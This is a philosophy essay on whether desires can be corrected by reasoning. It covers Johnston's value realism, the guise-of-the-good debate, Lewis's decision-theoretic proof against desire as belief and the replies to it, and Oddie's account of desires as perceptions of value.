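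Johnston argues against projectivists, who think people project their feelings onto a world that contains no value. He argues that they cannot properly distinguish the urge to turn knobs from revulsion at injuring other people's bodies, since on their view both are just psychological forces. If the urge faded, the knob-turner would have no reason to want it back. But someone who feels revulsion at injuring people does not think injuring them would be fine if the revulsion wore off. She wants to keep feeling it because, Johnston says, it lets her see something that would be there whether or not she felt it.

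If Johnston is right, experience can make a person's feelings less accurate. Many experienced target shooters wince and miss the first time they aim at an animal. Johnston thinks they become hunters partly by learning to ignore what their revulsion revealed. A projectivist would describe the same training as the loss of a feeling and see no error in it.

Johnston's realism doesn't require all creatures to want the same things. Vultures may sense something appealing in carrion that humans cannot detect, and both species may be right about their surroundings. He is stricter about disagreements between people. If a woman finds a landscape beautiful and her friends are unmoved, she may decide that she was being sentimental or that they are missing something. She can't settle the matter by saying that it is beautiful for her, as she might say that a tea gives her pleasant hallucinations but doesn't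 give them to others. Such disagreements give people a reason to look again, but don't guarantee that they will agree.

A feeling of appeal can mislead. Johnston admits that a thoroughly corrupt person might be happily absorbed in running a concentration camp. The work would make sense to him in the way that knob-turning does not. A projectivist can then ask why we should believe in real value if illusions of value move people just as effectively. Johnston answers that the same reasoning would lead to scepticism about the external world, because an illusion of a lake can also move a thirsty traveller. The answer has some force, but the traveller can discover the illusion by walking to where the lake appears to be. Johnston doesn't offer an equally simple test for the man who runs the camp.

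### Coffee for the love of Sophocles

Quinn and Johnston both assume that seeing something good in an action helps it make sense to the person who does it. Kieran Setiya, who rejects the guise of the good more generally, argues that it need not. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, traces the dispute to a remark by Joseph Raz, who wrote that he could not choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles. Setiya imagines someone saying that a woman is drinking coffee for this reason. A listener protests that this makes no sense. The speaker insists that it does, because the woman thinks that loving Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee, but this surely doesn't help the listener understand.

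Boswell adds the real case of a man named Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car approaching. It struck him that he should kneel in front of it. This seemed to make perfect sense, so he did it. The driver braked just in time and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and about 25 years later he still didn't know.

Baker uses a similar example against the appearance view. In it, the man with the urge to turn knobs also feels that there is a reason to turn them, but knows that this feeling is inaccurate. Baker thinks turning them would be no more intelligible to him than before.

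In reply, Boswell argues that an action makes sense to someone only if it seems good to her in a particular way. Merely seeming good is not enough, for much the same reason that "because it's true" is not a reason to believe something. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we may wonder where she got the idea, but we can see what she is trying to do. We can also understand the action in Baker's example if the person turning the knob is a prisoner in a dungeon who desperately feels that this will free her, although she knows that the door is locked.

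Boswell also considers a miser who always judges that giving his employees a bonus would be charitable, but is unmoved by the idea. Charity is a particular kind of good, yet the miser might still find the thought of giving a bonus unintelligible. Boswell answers that the miser assents to a proposition without feeling the value of charity. This is close to Johnston's view, and defenders of the guise of the good then have to explain what such a feeling is. Platts's outsider, who feels moved to gnaw the bones of the dead but can't say what is desirable about it, remains a difficult case. On Boswell's account, the gnawing should make no sense to the outsider. That may be true, but he still seems to want to do it.

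Boswell says that defenders of some versions of the guise of the good cannot use his reply. He attributes to Stampe and others the view that goodness belongs to the attitude of desiring as truth belongs to the attitude of believing. To believe that it is raining is to take this as true, but the belief is only about rain. Likewise, on this view, to want coffee is to take having coffee as good, but the desire is only about coffee. Boswell argues that such a desire cannot make drinking coffee intelligible, because it leaves out what is supposed to be good about drinking it.

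If he is right, the particular good must be part of what the desire represents. That would also make the desire easier to correct. Someone who wants coffee as a tribute to Sophocles can ask whether drinking it honours him, whereas someone to whom coffee merely seems good has much less to check.

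## Lewis's proof against desire as belief, 1988, and the replies to it

Daniel, the retired teacher, wants to live in the village where he grew up. If his desire is just a belief that living there would be good, then whatever corrects the belief also corrects the desire. Desire-as-belief therefore seems to offer the most direct argument from the guise of the good to the conclusion that reasoning can correct desires.

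In 1988 David Lewis, who sided with Hume, published a mathematical proof that a rational person's desires cannot match her beliefs about the good in this way. He gave a simpler proof in *Desire as belief II* (1999), first published in 1996. The result alarmed some realists about value. In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Hájek and Pettit quote Graham Oddie's remark that the argument, if sound, comes as close as any could to reducing realism to absurdity.

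### Degrees of belief and degrees of desire

Lewis worked within decision theory, which represents a rational person's state of mind with two sets of numbers. P(A) is her degree of belief in a proposition A, from 0 if she is certain it is false to 1 if she is certain it is true. V(A) is called the desirability of A, but it measures how much she wants A to be true, not how much A deserves to be wanted.

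In the version of decision theory Lewis took from Richard Jeffrey, desirability is a weighted average. Suppose Daniel thinks that if he moves, there is a 3/4 chance of a dry cottage and a 1/4 chance of a damp one. He values moving to a dry cottage at 1 and moving to a damp one at 0.2. The desirability of moving is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2, which is 0.8. The weights, 3/4 and 1/4, are conditional probabilities. P(X|A), the probability of X given A, is the probability that X and A are both true divided by the probability of A.

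A rational person also uses conditional probabilities to update her beliefs. When she learns that E is true, and nothing more, her new degree of belief in any proposition X should be her old P(X|E). This rule is called conditionalization.

Lewis's opponent holds that nobody can believe that something would be good without desiring it. Since beliefs and desires both come in degrees, Lewis took the natural formulation to be that the degrees match. He wrote A°, pronounced "A halo", for the proposition that A would be good, and stated the thesis as

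V(A) = P(A°).

If Daniel is 80 per cent sure that living in the village would be good, he should want to live there to degree 0.8. This simple version treats everything as either good or not good and requires a scale of desirability from 0 to 1.

### The proof

Let A be the proposition that Daniel moves to the village. The proof has four steps:

1. Before he learns whether he will move, the thesis implies that V(A) = P(A°).
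2. Suppose he learns that he will move. The thesis applies to rational people at all times, so his new V(A) equals his new degree of belief in A°, which is P(A°|A).
3. Learning that he will move does not change how desirable moving is to him, so his new V(A) equals his old one.
4. Therefore P(A°) = P(A°|A).

The assumption in step 3 is called Invariance. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows why it looks harmless. V(A) is the average value of the ways things might go if Daniel moves, weighted by their probabilities given that he moves. Learning that he will move doesn't change those weights, and Lewis assumes that it doesn't change the value of any complete way things might go.

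Step 4 implies that the news that Daniel will move is no evidence about whether moving would be good. This could reasonably be true for him at a particular moment, but the thesis requires it to stay true whatever he learns, which is impossible.

Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 50% chance that he will move and a 50% chance that moving would be good, and that neither bears on the other. His sister, who knows whether each proposition is true, tells him only that at least one of them is.

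| Possibility | Before | After the riddle |
|---|---|---|
| He moves, and moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He moves, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays away, and moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays away, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that moving would be good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same probability, given that he moves | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Daniel's belief that moving would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. But the riddle ruled out only a case in which he doesn't move, so he learned nothing from it about how things would go if he did. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of moving is still 1/2 for him. His desire no longer matches his belief, even though he reasoned correctly.

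Hájek and Pettit argue that the gap between belief and desire can be too large for a defender to say that they roughly match. If Daniel had started out only 10 per cent confident of each proposition, the riddle would have raised his belief that moving would be good to about 53 per cent and left his desire at 10 per cent. Williams grants that the proof needs all four possibilities to have some probability, but thinks the thesis is hardly worth defending if it holds only for people who have already ruled one out.

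Lewis concluded that we must give up either the thesis or conditionalization, and he gave up the thesis. Christian Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, suspects that the argument proves too much. An egoist thinks a rational person wants whatever she believes is best for her. A decision theorist thinks she wants whatever she believes has the highest expected value. If no belief can rationally require a desire, both are wrong, and so is everyone else with a theory of rational action. Piller's objection gives us a reason to look for a mistake in the proof but doesn't locate one.

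### What Daniel can learn

The sister's riddle mixes a fact about where Daniel will live with a claim about value. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, think this mixture causes the trouble. They describe each possible world as a pair, one part containing all the ordinary facts and the other all the facts about what is good. If a person's beliefs about the two parts are independent and she learns only ordinary facts, her desires for factual outcomes can match her beliefs about their goodness, and will go on matching them.

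This shows that the thesis is consistent in some nontrivial cases. But a realist who wants desires to be open to correction should hesitate to accept the conditions. If beliefs about value are independent of beliefs about facts, no factual discovery can change them. Daniel could visit the village, find it half empty, feel lonely all week, and still be exactly as confident that living there would be good.

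Bradley and List allow that the two kinds of belief may sometimes depend on each other, and argue that Invariance loses its appeal when they do. Suppose Daniel knows that he tends to move only when his friends have thought the plan over and approve. Learning that he will move then gives him evidence that moving would be good, and it wouldn't be surprising if he came to want it more. So a defender of the thesis can reject Invariance in these cases and let facts bear on value.

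Williams also doubts the proof's assumption that any proposition could be all that someone learns. Conditionalization is a rule for what to believe if E is all a person learns, and it doesn't imply that every proposition could be learned that way. Perhaps nobody could learn a plain fact about where Daniel will live without changing some of her views about what is good. Williams thinks this is the natural place to resist the proof, but anyone who does so has to explain which propositions can be learned on their own. The riddle may be odd, but it is easy enough to understand, and Daniel has every reason to believe his sister.

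### Does getting what one wants change how much one wants it?

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject Invariance, arguing that it conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation of that theory, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. A tautology, such as "Daniel either will or won't move", is never news, so its desirability stays at a neutral point, which Jeffrey set at 0.

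Suppose Daniel thinks it 40 per cent likely that he will move. On Jeffrey's scale, moving might have a desirability of +6 and not moving −4, because the average, 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4, must be 0. If he later becomes 90 per cent sure that he will move, the desirabilities become +1 and −9. Moving is still ten points better than not moving, but learning that he will move would now be less good news. Once he is certain, the desirability of moving is 0. Learning that he will move has therefore changed the desirability of moving, contrary to Invariance.

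Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with Socrates' claim in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they lack. They also point out that nobody would pay to bring about something they know has already happened.

It is less clear that this rescues the thesis in a form a realist would want. If the thesis holds and the desirability of moving falls to neutral once Daniel is certain he will move, then his belief that moving would be good must weaken too. Yet as he unpacks his boxes, Daniel may be surer than ever that it is good to live there. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, while the ranking of worlds from better to worse stays the same. That answer is reasonable if the numbers measure how much difference an event makes, but strange if they measure how confident someone is that the event is good.

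The conflict may also lie within the standard theory. Stefánsson (2014) says in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that both Jeffrey and James Joyce accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. A defender of Lewis could keep Invariance and let the neutral point move instead. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this option but do not pursue it.

Lewis had his own argument for Invariance. A fully specific possibility settles everything relevant, including what is good in it, so anyone valuing it needs only to go by what it specifies. Lewis does not think pain is good, but he values highly the possibility in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. Because of his actual opinion about pain, he thinks this possibility is wildly improbable, but he doesn't value it less. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to specify how good it is that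 it obtains, and so would be partly about itself. They see no reason why someone who believes that rain tomorrow would be good must also believe in propositions of that kind.

### Ann and Bob overboard

The simple version of the thesis fails even without Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat and may drown. Someone on board is almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and almost certain that it would be good to save Bob. She also finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis then requires her degree of belief that saving both would be good to be nearly 2, but degrees of belief cannot exceed 1.

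A defender could lower the other numbers, but the result would be absurd. If six friends had fallen in, her confidence that it would be good to save any given one of them could be at most one in six. The defender could instead insist that saving both is barely better than saving one. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), an earlier draft of the same paper, considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. The thesis implies that she should want to save both only slightly more than she wants to save Ann, so she should make very little effort to rescue Bob once Ann is safe.

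How confident a person is that something is good differs from how good she thinks it is. She may be certain that a biscuit would be good and want it only a little. This example seems decisive, and it is easier to follow than Lewis's proof.

The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees, so that the strength of a desire depends on how good its object might be as well as on how likely it is to be good. Lewis extended his proof to such a version, but the extended proof also relies on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that the repaired thesis is consistent provided that "good to degree 5" doesn't always pick out the same worlds. In the draft's example, a voter who dreads a Liberal Democrat victory hears the party's leader speak and decides that it wouldn't be so bad. The party wins in the same worlds as before, but she now considers those worlds better than she did.

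### Good news and good results

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that a defender of desire as belief can escape the proof by replacing Jeffrey's evidential theory of desirability with a causal one. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of A depends on what A would be a sign of, while in causal decision theory it depends on what A would bring about. The two theories use different kinds of supposition. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" uses the evidential kind, and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would probably have survived" uses the causal kind.

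Newcomb's problem separates the two theories. A player can take both a clear box and a closed box, or only the closed one. The clear box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty. Taking only the closed box would be excellent news, because it would be strong evidence that the $1 million is there. But the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more, and causal decision theorists recommend doing so.

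Invariance fails for causal desirability. In Newcomb's problem, a player who thinks the closed box is as likely as not to contain the million should value taking both boxes at $501,000. If she then learns that she will take both, she infers that the closed box is almost certainly empty, and the value drops to about $11,000. So step 3 of Lewis's proof fails for causal desirability.

Lewis used causal decision theory to say which acts are worth choosing, but thought that the evidential theory measures desire. Williams's example of a player who wakes the next day and can't remember what she did gives this view of desire some support. If she cares only about money, she will surely hope that she took just the closed box. Byrne and Hájek, however, find it odd that someone could want above all to do something, be fully able to do it, and yet be rational in doing the opposite.

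Williams argues that the causal theory gives the defender no easy escape from Lewis's proof. Supposing twice that Daniel moves has the same effect as supposing it once, so there is always some change of mind that leaves the causal desirability of moving unchanged. This restores a form of step 3. The rest of the proof depends on how causal suppositions behave. On two standard accounts, one based on objective chances and the other on hypotheses about what depends causally on what, Lewis's contradiction returns for certain well-informed people.

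Joyce favours an account that uses the truth of counterfactual conditionals, and it does escape. Williams rejects it because of the choices it can recommend. In his example, the devil offers two sweets to anyone who will flip a fair coin a huge number of times, but sends the player to hell if every flip lands heads. Anyone who declines gets one sweet. According to some theories of counterfactuals, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Joyce's account then gives no weight to the possibility of hell and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

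That objection depends on disputed theories of counterfactuals, so the causal theory may still offer a way around Lewis's proof. But it doesn't solve the problem of Ann and Bob. The result of saving both is about twice as good as that of saving one, so the simple thesis still requires impossible degrees of belief under the causal theory.

Byrne and Hájek offer two other replies. The first is that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents, whose beliefs have exact numerical degrees. Ordinary people would then be exempt, but this reply is awkward for anyone who hopes that reasoning corrects desires, because it implies that a person's desires could match her judgements only if she were not perfectly rational. The second is that decision theory cannot express what Hume's opponents believe. Those opponents would then have to explain in some other way how a desire should change in response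 to new evidence.

### When "good" picks out different things

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that it treats A° as the same proposition throughout. If "good" works somewhat like "here", it may pick out one property before Daniel hears the riddle and another afterwards. The probability of the original proposition still rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But his desire must now match his belief in the proposition that "moving would be good" expresses after the riddle, and the probability of that proposition may be 1/2.

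Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because if A° may be any proposition, one can nearly always find one whose probability happens to equal the strength of the desire. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy. They also show that several established ethical theories make "good" or "right" shift in this way, so nobody has to invent the shift just to avoid the proof.

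On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore discussed, Daniel's sentence "Moving would be good" means that he approves of moving. The belief he expresses then changes with his attitudes, so it cannot show that they are mistaken. The theory also makes disagreement puzzling. If Daniel says that moving would be good and his sister says that it wouldn't, he reports his approval and she reports her disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people may assume that their minds work alike, so that a difference in attitude is a sign that somebody has gone wrong.

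Their example of "right" leaves more room for correction. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that maximizes expected goodness, based on the expectations of the person acting. What counts as right for Daniel then changes with his information, so the proof doesn't apply, but goodness can stay fixed and he can be wrong about it.

This also answers Piller's worry about decision theory. The belief that an option maximizes one's own expected value is a belief about one's state of mind, and it changes when that state changes. Lewis's proof therefore doesn't rule out that this belief requires a desire.

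Hájek and Pettit concede that Hume might not have objected. He wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on desire, and a belief about one's own approval is not such a belief.

### Goodness on the supposition that Daniel moves

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts Invariance, keeps the evidential theory, and still thinks the proof is unsound. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that it would be good for a good state of affairs to obtain, so a rational person is certain of it, and according to the thesis V(H) = 1. For similar reasons, V(not-H) = 0. Given Invariance and the rule that desirability is an average, Campbell derives V(A) = P(H|A). Since the thesis equates V(A) with P(A°), it follows that

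P(A°) = P(H|A).

So if the thesis is true, Daniel's belief that moving would be good is a conditional belief. It is his confidence, supposing that he moves, that something good will be the case. In the table above, A° is a separate fact that might hold whether or not he moves, and Campbell objects that this assumes the thesis is false.

But the sister's riddle is also a problem for Campbell. If A° is a proposition, she can tell Daniel that either A or A° is true. This raises P(A°) and leaves P(H|A) unchanged, so the two cannot always be equal. Lewis had argued for a general result of this kind in 1976, that no proposition's probability can systematically match a given conditional probability. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from Lewis's, and that the earlier results are controversial. That is true, but it would still be an argument against the thesis.

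It may be better to admit that the belief is conditional and stop looking for a proposition to match it. Huw Price proposed in 1989 that V(A) = P(A°|A). In the table, that probability is 1/2 both before and after the riddle, just as the desire is. Lewis did not try to refute this view. As Campbell explains, he argued that it amounts to saying that V(A) = P(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Lewis called that position "comparatively simple and unproblematic" and objected only that it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism.

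This was a large concession, because if a single G is the standard for everyone, then two rational people who start with the same degrees of belief and receive the same evidence will want the same things to the same degree. Lewis presumably thought this too extreme to need refuting, but nothing in his proof counts against it. Campbell's own version avoids the consequence by letting H vary from person to person, so that equally well-informed people can want different things. Whether corrected desires would converge therefore depends on whether there is one standard of goodness or many, which the mathematics does not settle.

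In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome had already proposed a version that allows degrees of goodness. He thinks a rational person wants a thing to a degree equal to its expected goodness. In symbols, V(A) is the sum of i × P(Gᵢ|A), where Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i.

Suppose Daniel is unsure whether living where one grew up is good in itself. If it is, the world will be good to degree 8 if he moves back, and if it isn't, only to degree 2. He thinks the two equally likely, so his desire to move back has degree 5. Then a friend whose judgement he trusts tells him that this supposed good is just nostalgia, and his confidence in it falls to 25 per cent. His desire should then fall to 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. He has learned about the worth of something he wants for its own sake, not about a means to it, so in this case evidence about the good ought to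 weaken a final desire.

The formula does not guarantee this result, because Broome intends Humeans to accept it too. They can say that what people want ultimately makes one world better than another. If Daniel's own desires fix how good each world is, his friend can tell him about the village, or about himself, but cannot show him that what he ultimately wants is worthless. The 2015 draft shows that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's once one can sort worlds by how good they are, so it is not surprising that the formula doesn't settle the dispute between Hume and his opponents. Williams thinks Hume's opponents will also want more than Broome offers. Broome connects desire with beliefs about how good whole outcomes are, but they would also like people to be moved by the belief that giving this money to charity is good.

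### What the proof leaves standing

Lewis's result applies to views on which the strength of a desire must equal the strength of a belief. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that anyone who believes a thing is good has some desire for it. It also doesn't rule out a view such as Gregory's, on which a desire is a belief about reasons, as long as the strength of the desire need not equal the person's confidence.

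Bradley and Stefánsson add that a Humean can accept even the strict thesis if it is read as a rule of rationality. Michael Smith allowed that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together, and denied only that they are the same state. A person who breaks the rule may be irrational, but she still has the desire. Broome's formula likewise gives the amount by which Daniel's desire should fall when he hears his friend's opinion, which may differ from how far it actually falls.

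The appearance view escapes the proof more simply, because an appearance is not a degree of belief, and nobody expects appearances, such as the look of the Müller-Lyer lines, to obey conditionalization. So the riddle can make Daniel more confident that moving would be good without making the village seem any better to him.

The proof does become relevant if a defender of the appearance view adds that a thing must seem exactly as good to an ideally rational person as she is confident that it is good. Oddie has described an ideal agent whose desires and judgements of value are in harmony, and Lewis's simple thesis is one way to make that ideal precise. Daniel could meet this precise ideal only if the village began to seem a third better to him as soon as his sister told him her riddle.

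## Oddie, 2005 to 2018: desires as evidence about value

If the village merely seems good to Daniel, his desire to live there is not a belief about value, but it could still be evidence for one. A road that looks wet gives people some reason to believe that it is wet, and perhaps a life that looks good gives them some reason to believe that it is good. Graham Oddie (2005), in *Value, Reality, and Desire*, built a theory of value on this idea. Chappell (2007), in *Value, Reality and Desire*, a review that shares the book's title, finds three claims at the centre of it:

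1. Values affect people causally, and people can know about values because of these effects.
2. Nobody can know about value without having experiences of value, although the experiences alone are not enough for knowledge.
3. Desires are those experiences.

Oddie is a strong realist about value and denies that facts about value reduce to facts of any other sort. He doesn't need a special faculty of intuition for detecting value, as such a realist might seem to, because the experiences he treats as evidence about value are ordinary desires, such as wanting lunch.

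### Desires as data

Purely formal rules contribute little to a theory of value. One such rule is that if health is better than wealth, and wealth is better than fame, then health is better than fame. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is better than anything else, can consistently accept this rule. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, Oddie concludes that anyone who rejects nihilism needs evidence for particular claims, such as that pleasure is better than pain. He thinks such evidence is abundant, because things constantly seem good or bad to people. This evidence is defeasible, meaning that further information can outweigh or cancel it.

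Beliefs about value couldn't serve as the basic data, since each would itself need support. Perceptions and desires can supply that support because neither requires belief, as the Müller-Lyer lines and the smoker's cigarette showed. Oddie admits that some emotions don't require belief either, so the argument doesn't prove that desires are the data.

Daniel could use his desire as evidence, much as he uses what he sees. If he wants to live in the village only after a few drinks, he should discount the desire. If he has wanted it for years, in good moods and bad, he has a better reason to believe that living there would be good. He might also ask whether people who have tried living there still want to.

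Oddie adapts Quinn's radio case to show how such evidence can fail. A demon makes radios seem good to a woman, so that she feels drawn to turn them on and satisfied when she hears them. Unlike Quinn's man, she sees some point in what she does. But if she finds out about the demon, her desire no longer gives her a reason to turn on radios, just as the Müller-Lyer lines give someone who knows the illusion no reason to believe that they differ in length. Some philosophers think that evolutionary explanations of human desires should have a similar effect.

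Learning about the demon changes the woman's belief about radios, but playing them may still seem as good to her as before. Oddie's theory explains how reasoning can correct beliefs that rest on desires, but it doesn't imply that correcting a belief will change the desire.

The claim that desires are experiences of value also doesn't imply realism. A nihilist can accept it, and Oddie points out that an idealist, who holds that value consists only in these experiences, can accept it too.

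### "It is good, but I do not want it"

As Stampe noted, a woman can consistently say that a swim would be good although she doesn't want one. Still, this is odd to say of oneself, though not of somebody else. If judging a thing good requires wanting it, the oddness is easy to explain, because the speaker denies having a desire that her own judgement requires. Chappell notes that realists have reason to avoid this explanation, because it suggests that calling something good merely expresses a feeling about it. Oddie also considers the explanation that "x is good" implies "I have reason to want x", so that the speaker admits to a reason and then ignores it.

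Oddie prefers to explain the oddness by how people usually come to believe that things are good. Most people who believe that a swim would be good believe it because a swim seems good to them, which on Oddie's view means they want one. The speaker asserts the belief but denies having the usual evidence for it, though she may have other evidence, such as a friend's recommendation. Chappell compares the sentence "The rose is red, but it does not look red to me", which makes sense in strange lighting. Johnston's weary lecturer, who still believed in his course after it had stopped appealing to him, could say something similar about teaching it.

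Oddie therefore allows a gap between desiring a thing and believing it good, but none between desiring it and experiencing it as good. Chappell argues that there is a gap here too, citing Iago, who sees another man's goodness and hates him for it. Chappell quotes Iago's complaint about "a daily beauty in his life" as a remark about Othello. Iago actually says it of Cassio, but this doesn't affect the objection.

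The case is less clear than it looks, because the object of a desire is not usually a person. The question is whether Iago wants what Cassio has, and the rest of the line, "that makes me ugly", suggests that he does. He may want to ruin Cassio because he can't be like him. Chappell himself wonders why seeing that a person is good should make anyone desire that person. In 2017 Oddie answered that desires are appearances of value but not all appearances of value are desires, since people and works of art may call for love or delight instead.

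Chappell suggests that Oddie should say only that desiring a thing is *typically* experiencing it as good, which would leave room for envy and pure malice. This would be a significant concession, because some desires would then be no evidence of value, and people would need a way to tell which ones.

### Why think that desires present things as good?

In 2005 Oddie argued that whatever a person desires strikes her as something to pursue. He took the good to be just what people need to pursue, and concluded that whatever she desires strikes her as good. By 2017 he had found a mistake in this argument. Even if the good is what people need to pursue, it doesn't follow that what strikes her as something to pursue also strikes her as good. Similarly, the morning star may strike someone as the brightest body in the morning sky without striking her as the brightest in the evening sky, even though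 it is both.

His replacement starts from fitting attitude theories, according to which a thing has a value if and only if a certain attitude to it is fitting. For example, the admirable is whatever it is fitting to admire, and the good might be whatever it is fitting to desire.

The theory needs an account of "fitting". Suppose a fitting attitude is one that people ought to have. If a demon threatens to cause a disaster unless you admire him, you ought to admire him, so admiring him would be fitting even though he isn't admirable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem. Oddie avoids it by saying that an attitude is fitting when it is accurate. Admiring the demon presents him as admirable, which he isn't, so the admiration is unfitting even though it would prevent the disaster.

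Krister Bykvist raised another difficulty, using a world of happy egrets in which nobody ever exists who could favour anything. This world has some degree of value, so some attitude must fit it. Delight can't be that attitude, because delighting in a state of affairs requires believing that it is actual, and nobody can coherently believe that nobody has attitudes. But someone can prefer such a world to a barren one without believing that it exists. Oddie concludes that the attitude that fits goodness must present things as good without requiring the belief that they are actual, and that desire is the simplest candidate.

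The argument supports Oddie's view only if some version of the fitting attitude theory is true. Bykvist took the egrets as a reason to give up the theory, and a Humean can agree with him. Even so, Oddie has shown that his view and the theory suit each other well. His account of fittingness also explains how a desire can be inaccurate even when having it is useful or obligatory, which matters for whether desires can be corrected.

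### Value as refined desire

A less demanding view than Oddie's is that value consists in what people desire after refining their desires. Oddie discusses this view in the chapter "Value as refined desire" of his 2005 book, before arguing for realism. Raw desires seem unsuitable as a basis for value because they differ so much between people. If wanting the village made it good, it would be good for Daniel and worthless to his sister, who can't stand it. According to a review of *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, Oddie's chapter in the handbook explores several ways to use desires to construct a value that is the same for everyone, and finds many problems with them.

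An example shows why someone might hope that refinement would help. Suppose one neighbour wants a concert hall with a strength of 8 and another wants it with a strength of 2. Each respects the other's judgement, so each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's position, to 6.5 and 3.5. Repeating this takes them to 5.75 and 4.25, and if they keep going they both approach 5. An idealist could say that the hall's value is 5 and that the first neighbour originally wanted it too much.

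This gives desires a standard, and they converge on it. But if the neighbours had started at 4 and 0, they would have settled on 2, although the hall would have been the same. The procedure produces agreement whether or not the hall is worth having. A realist can also recommend that the neighbours listen to each other, because each may have noticed something the other missed. But for her, refining desires is a way of finding out what the hall is worth, so the neighbours could agree and both be wrong.

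### The problem of partiality

If value is the same for everyone, and a preference is accurate only when it matches the order of value, then two people with opposite preferences cannot both be right. This is a difficulty for realists that idealists don't face in the same form.

Oddie imagines two conservationists. Erin grew up watching egrets in a local wetland and leaves a lucrative hedge fund job to save it from developers. Tammy, ten thousand miles away, has no talent for fieldwork, so she stays in real estate and gives her spare money to protect the takahe, a New Zealand bird once thought extinct. If saving the takahe would do more good, Erin's preference for the wetland is inaccurate. She should then apparently go back to the hedge fund and send her salary to New Zealand, a conclusion Oddie finds unbelievable.

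If the two projects were equally good, Erin should be indifferent between them, but she is devoted to the wetland. Some philosophers think that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, and that a person may then prefer either. Oddie grants that this would excuse some differences in preference, but it wouldn't excuse Erin's if the takahe project were better or the two projects were exactly equal.

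### Near and far

Oddie's best-known answer is an analogy with vision. Dom and Eric look at two objects of the same size, and each stands closer to a different one. The nearer object appears larger to each man, but neither misperceives anything, because people always see from a particular position. Oddie argues that if desires are appearances of value, they should also vary with a person's position.

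He applies this to a parent whose daughter is in terrible pain. A stranger is in exactly the same pain, and there is only one dose of morphine. Most parents would want their daughter to have it. Oddie thinks this preference is fitting because the daughter is closer to the parent in what he calls value space. He doesn't think the parent should believe the stranger's pain is less bad or be indifferent to it.

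The numbers in this example are not Oddie's. Ruth and Sam each have a child in pain, and relieving either child's pain has a value of 10. Each parent is at a distance of 1 from their own child and 5 from the other's, and a good's apparent value is its real value divided by its distance.

| | Relief for Ruth's child (value 10) | Relief for Sam's child (value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| How good it seems to Ruth | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
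| How good it seems to Sam | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 10 ÷ 1 = 10 |

Both parents can allow for distance and work out that the two outcomes are equally good. They then agree completely about value, but each still properly wants the morphine for their own child. Further evidence about value would not bring their desires together, because neither parent is wrong about value. So even if Oddie is right that values are the same for everyone, and everyone came to know them, people's desires might never converge.

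Distance can also make it fitting to prefer the lesser good. If relieving Sam's child had a value of 12, it would seem to Ruth to have a value of 2.4, which is still below 10. Oddie accepts this kind of result because he thinks it would be strange if closeness mattered when two goods were equal but stopped mattering as soon as one was slightly better. A large enough difference in value can still outweigh closeness. If Sam's child would die without the drug, and saving him had a value of 100, it would seem to Ruth to have a value of 20, and she should want him to have the drug.

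Chappell calls the appeal to perspective rich and promising. It explains how desires could differ without anyone being mistaken, but when we judge things by sight, we correct for perspective. A shopper who wants the larger of two melons allows for the fact that one is further away. If she knows that they are the same size, she doesn't prefer the nearer one for looking bigger. The analogy explains Ruth's preference, but she knows that the things she is comparing are equally good, so Oddie needs a further argument that she may act on how good they seem from where she stands.

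The theory also needs a way to measure distance that doesn't depend on how much people care. However weak or strong someone's desire for a good of value 10, it would be exactly strong enough at some distance. A man who barely minds the suffering of foreigners could say that it has a value of 10 and that he is at a distance of 100. If his indifference determined that distance, his desires could never be too weak. Parenthood, promises and shared history would be better measures, and Oddie gives Erin a long history with her wetland. But he admits that talk of distance in value space remains somewhat metaphorical.

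### Wanting to be a certain way

Oddie tries to do without the metaphor by giving a different account of what desires are about. On the usual view, a person wants some proposition to be true. Suppose Oliver and Orlando are rivals in a cross-country ski race, and both say they want to win the gold medal. On the usual view they want different things, because Oliver wants it to be true that Oliver wins and Orlando wants it to be true that Orlando wins. Oddie thinks it is more natural to say that they want the same thing, namely to win. On his account, each of them wants a property, a way for a person to be.

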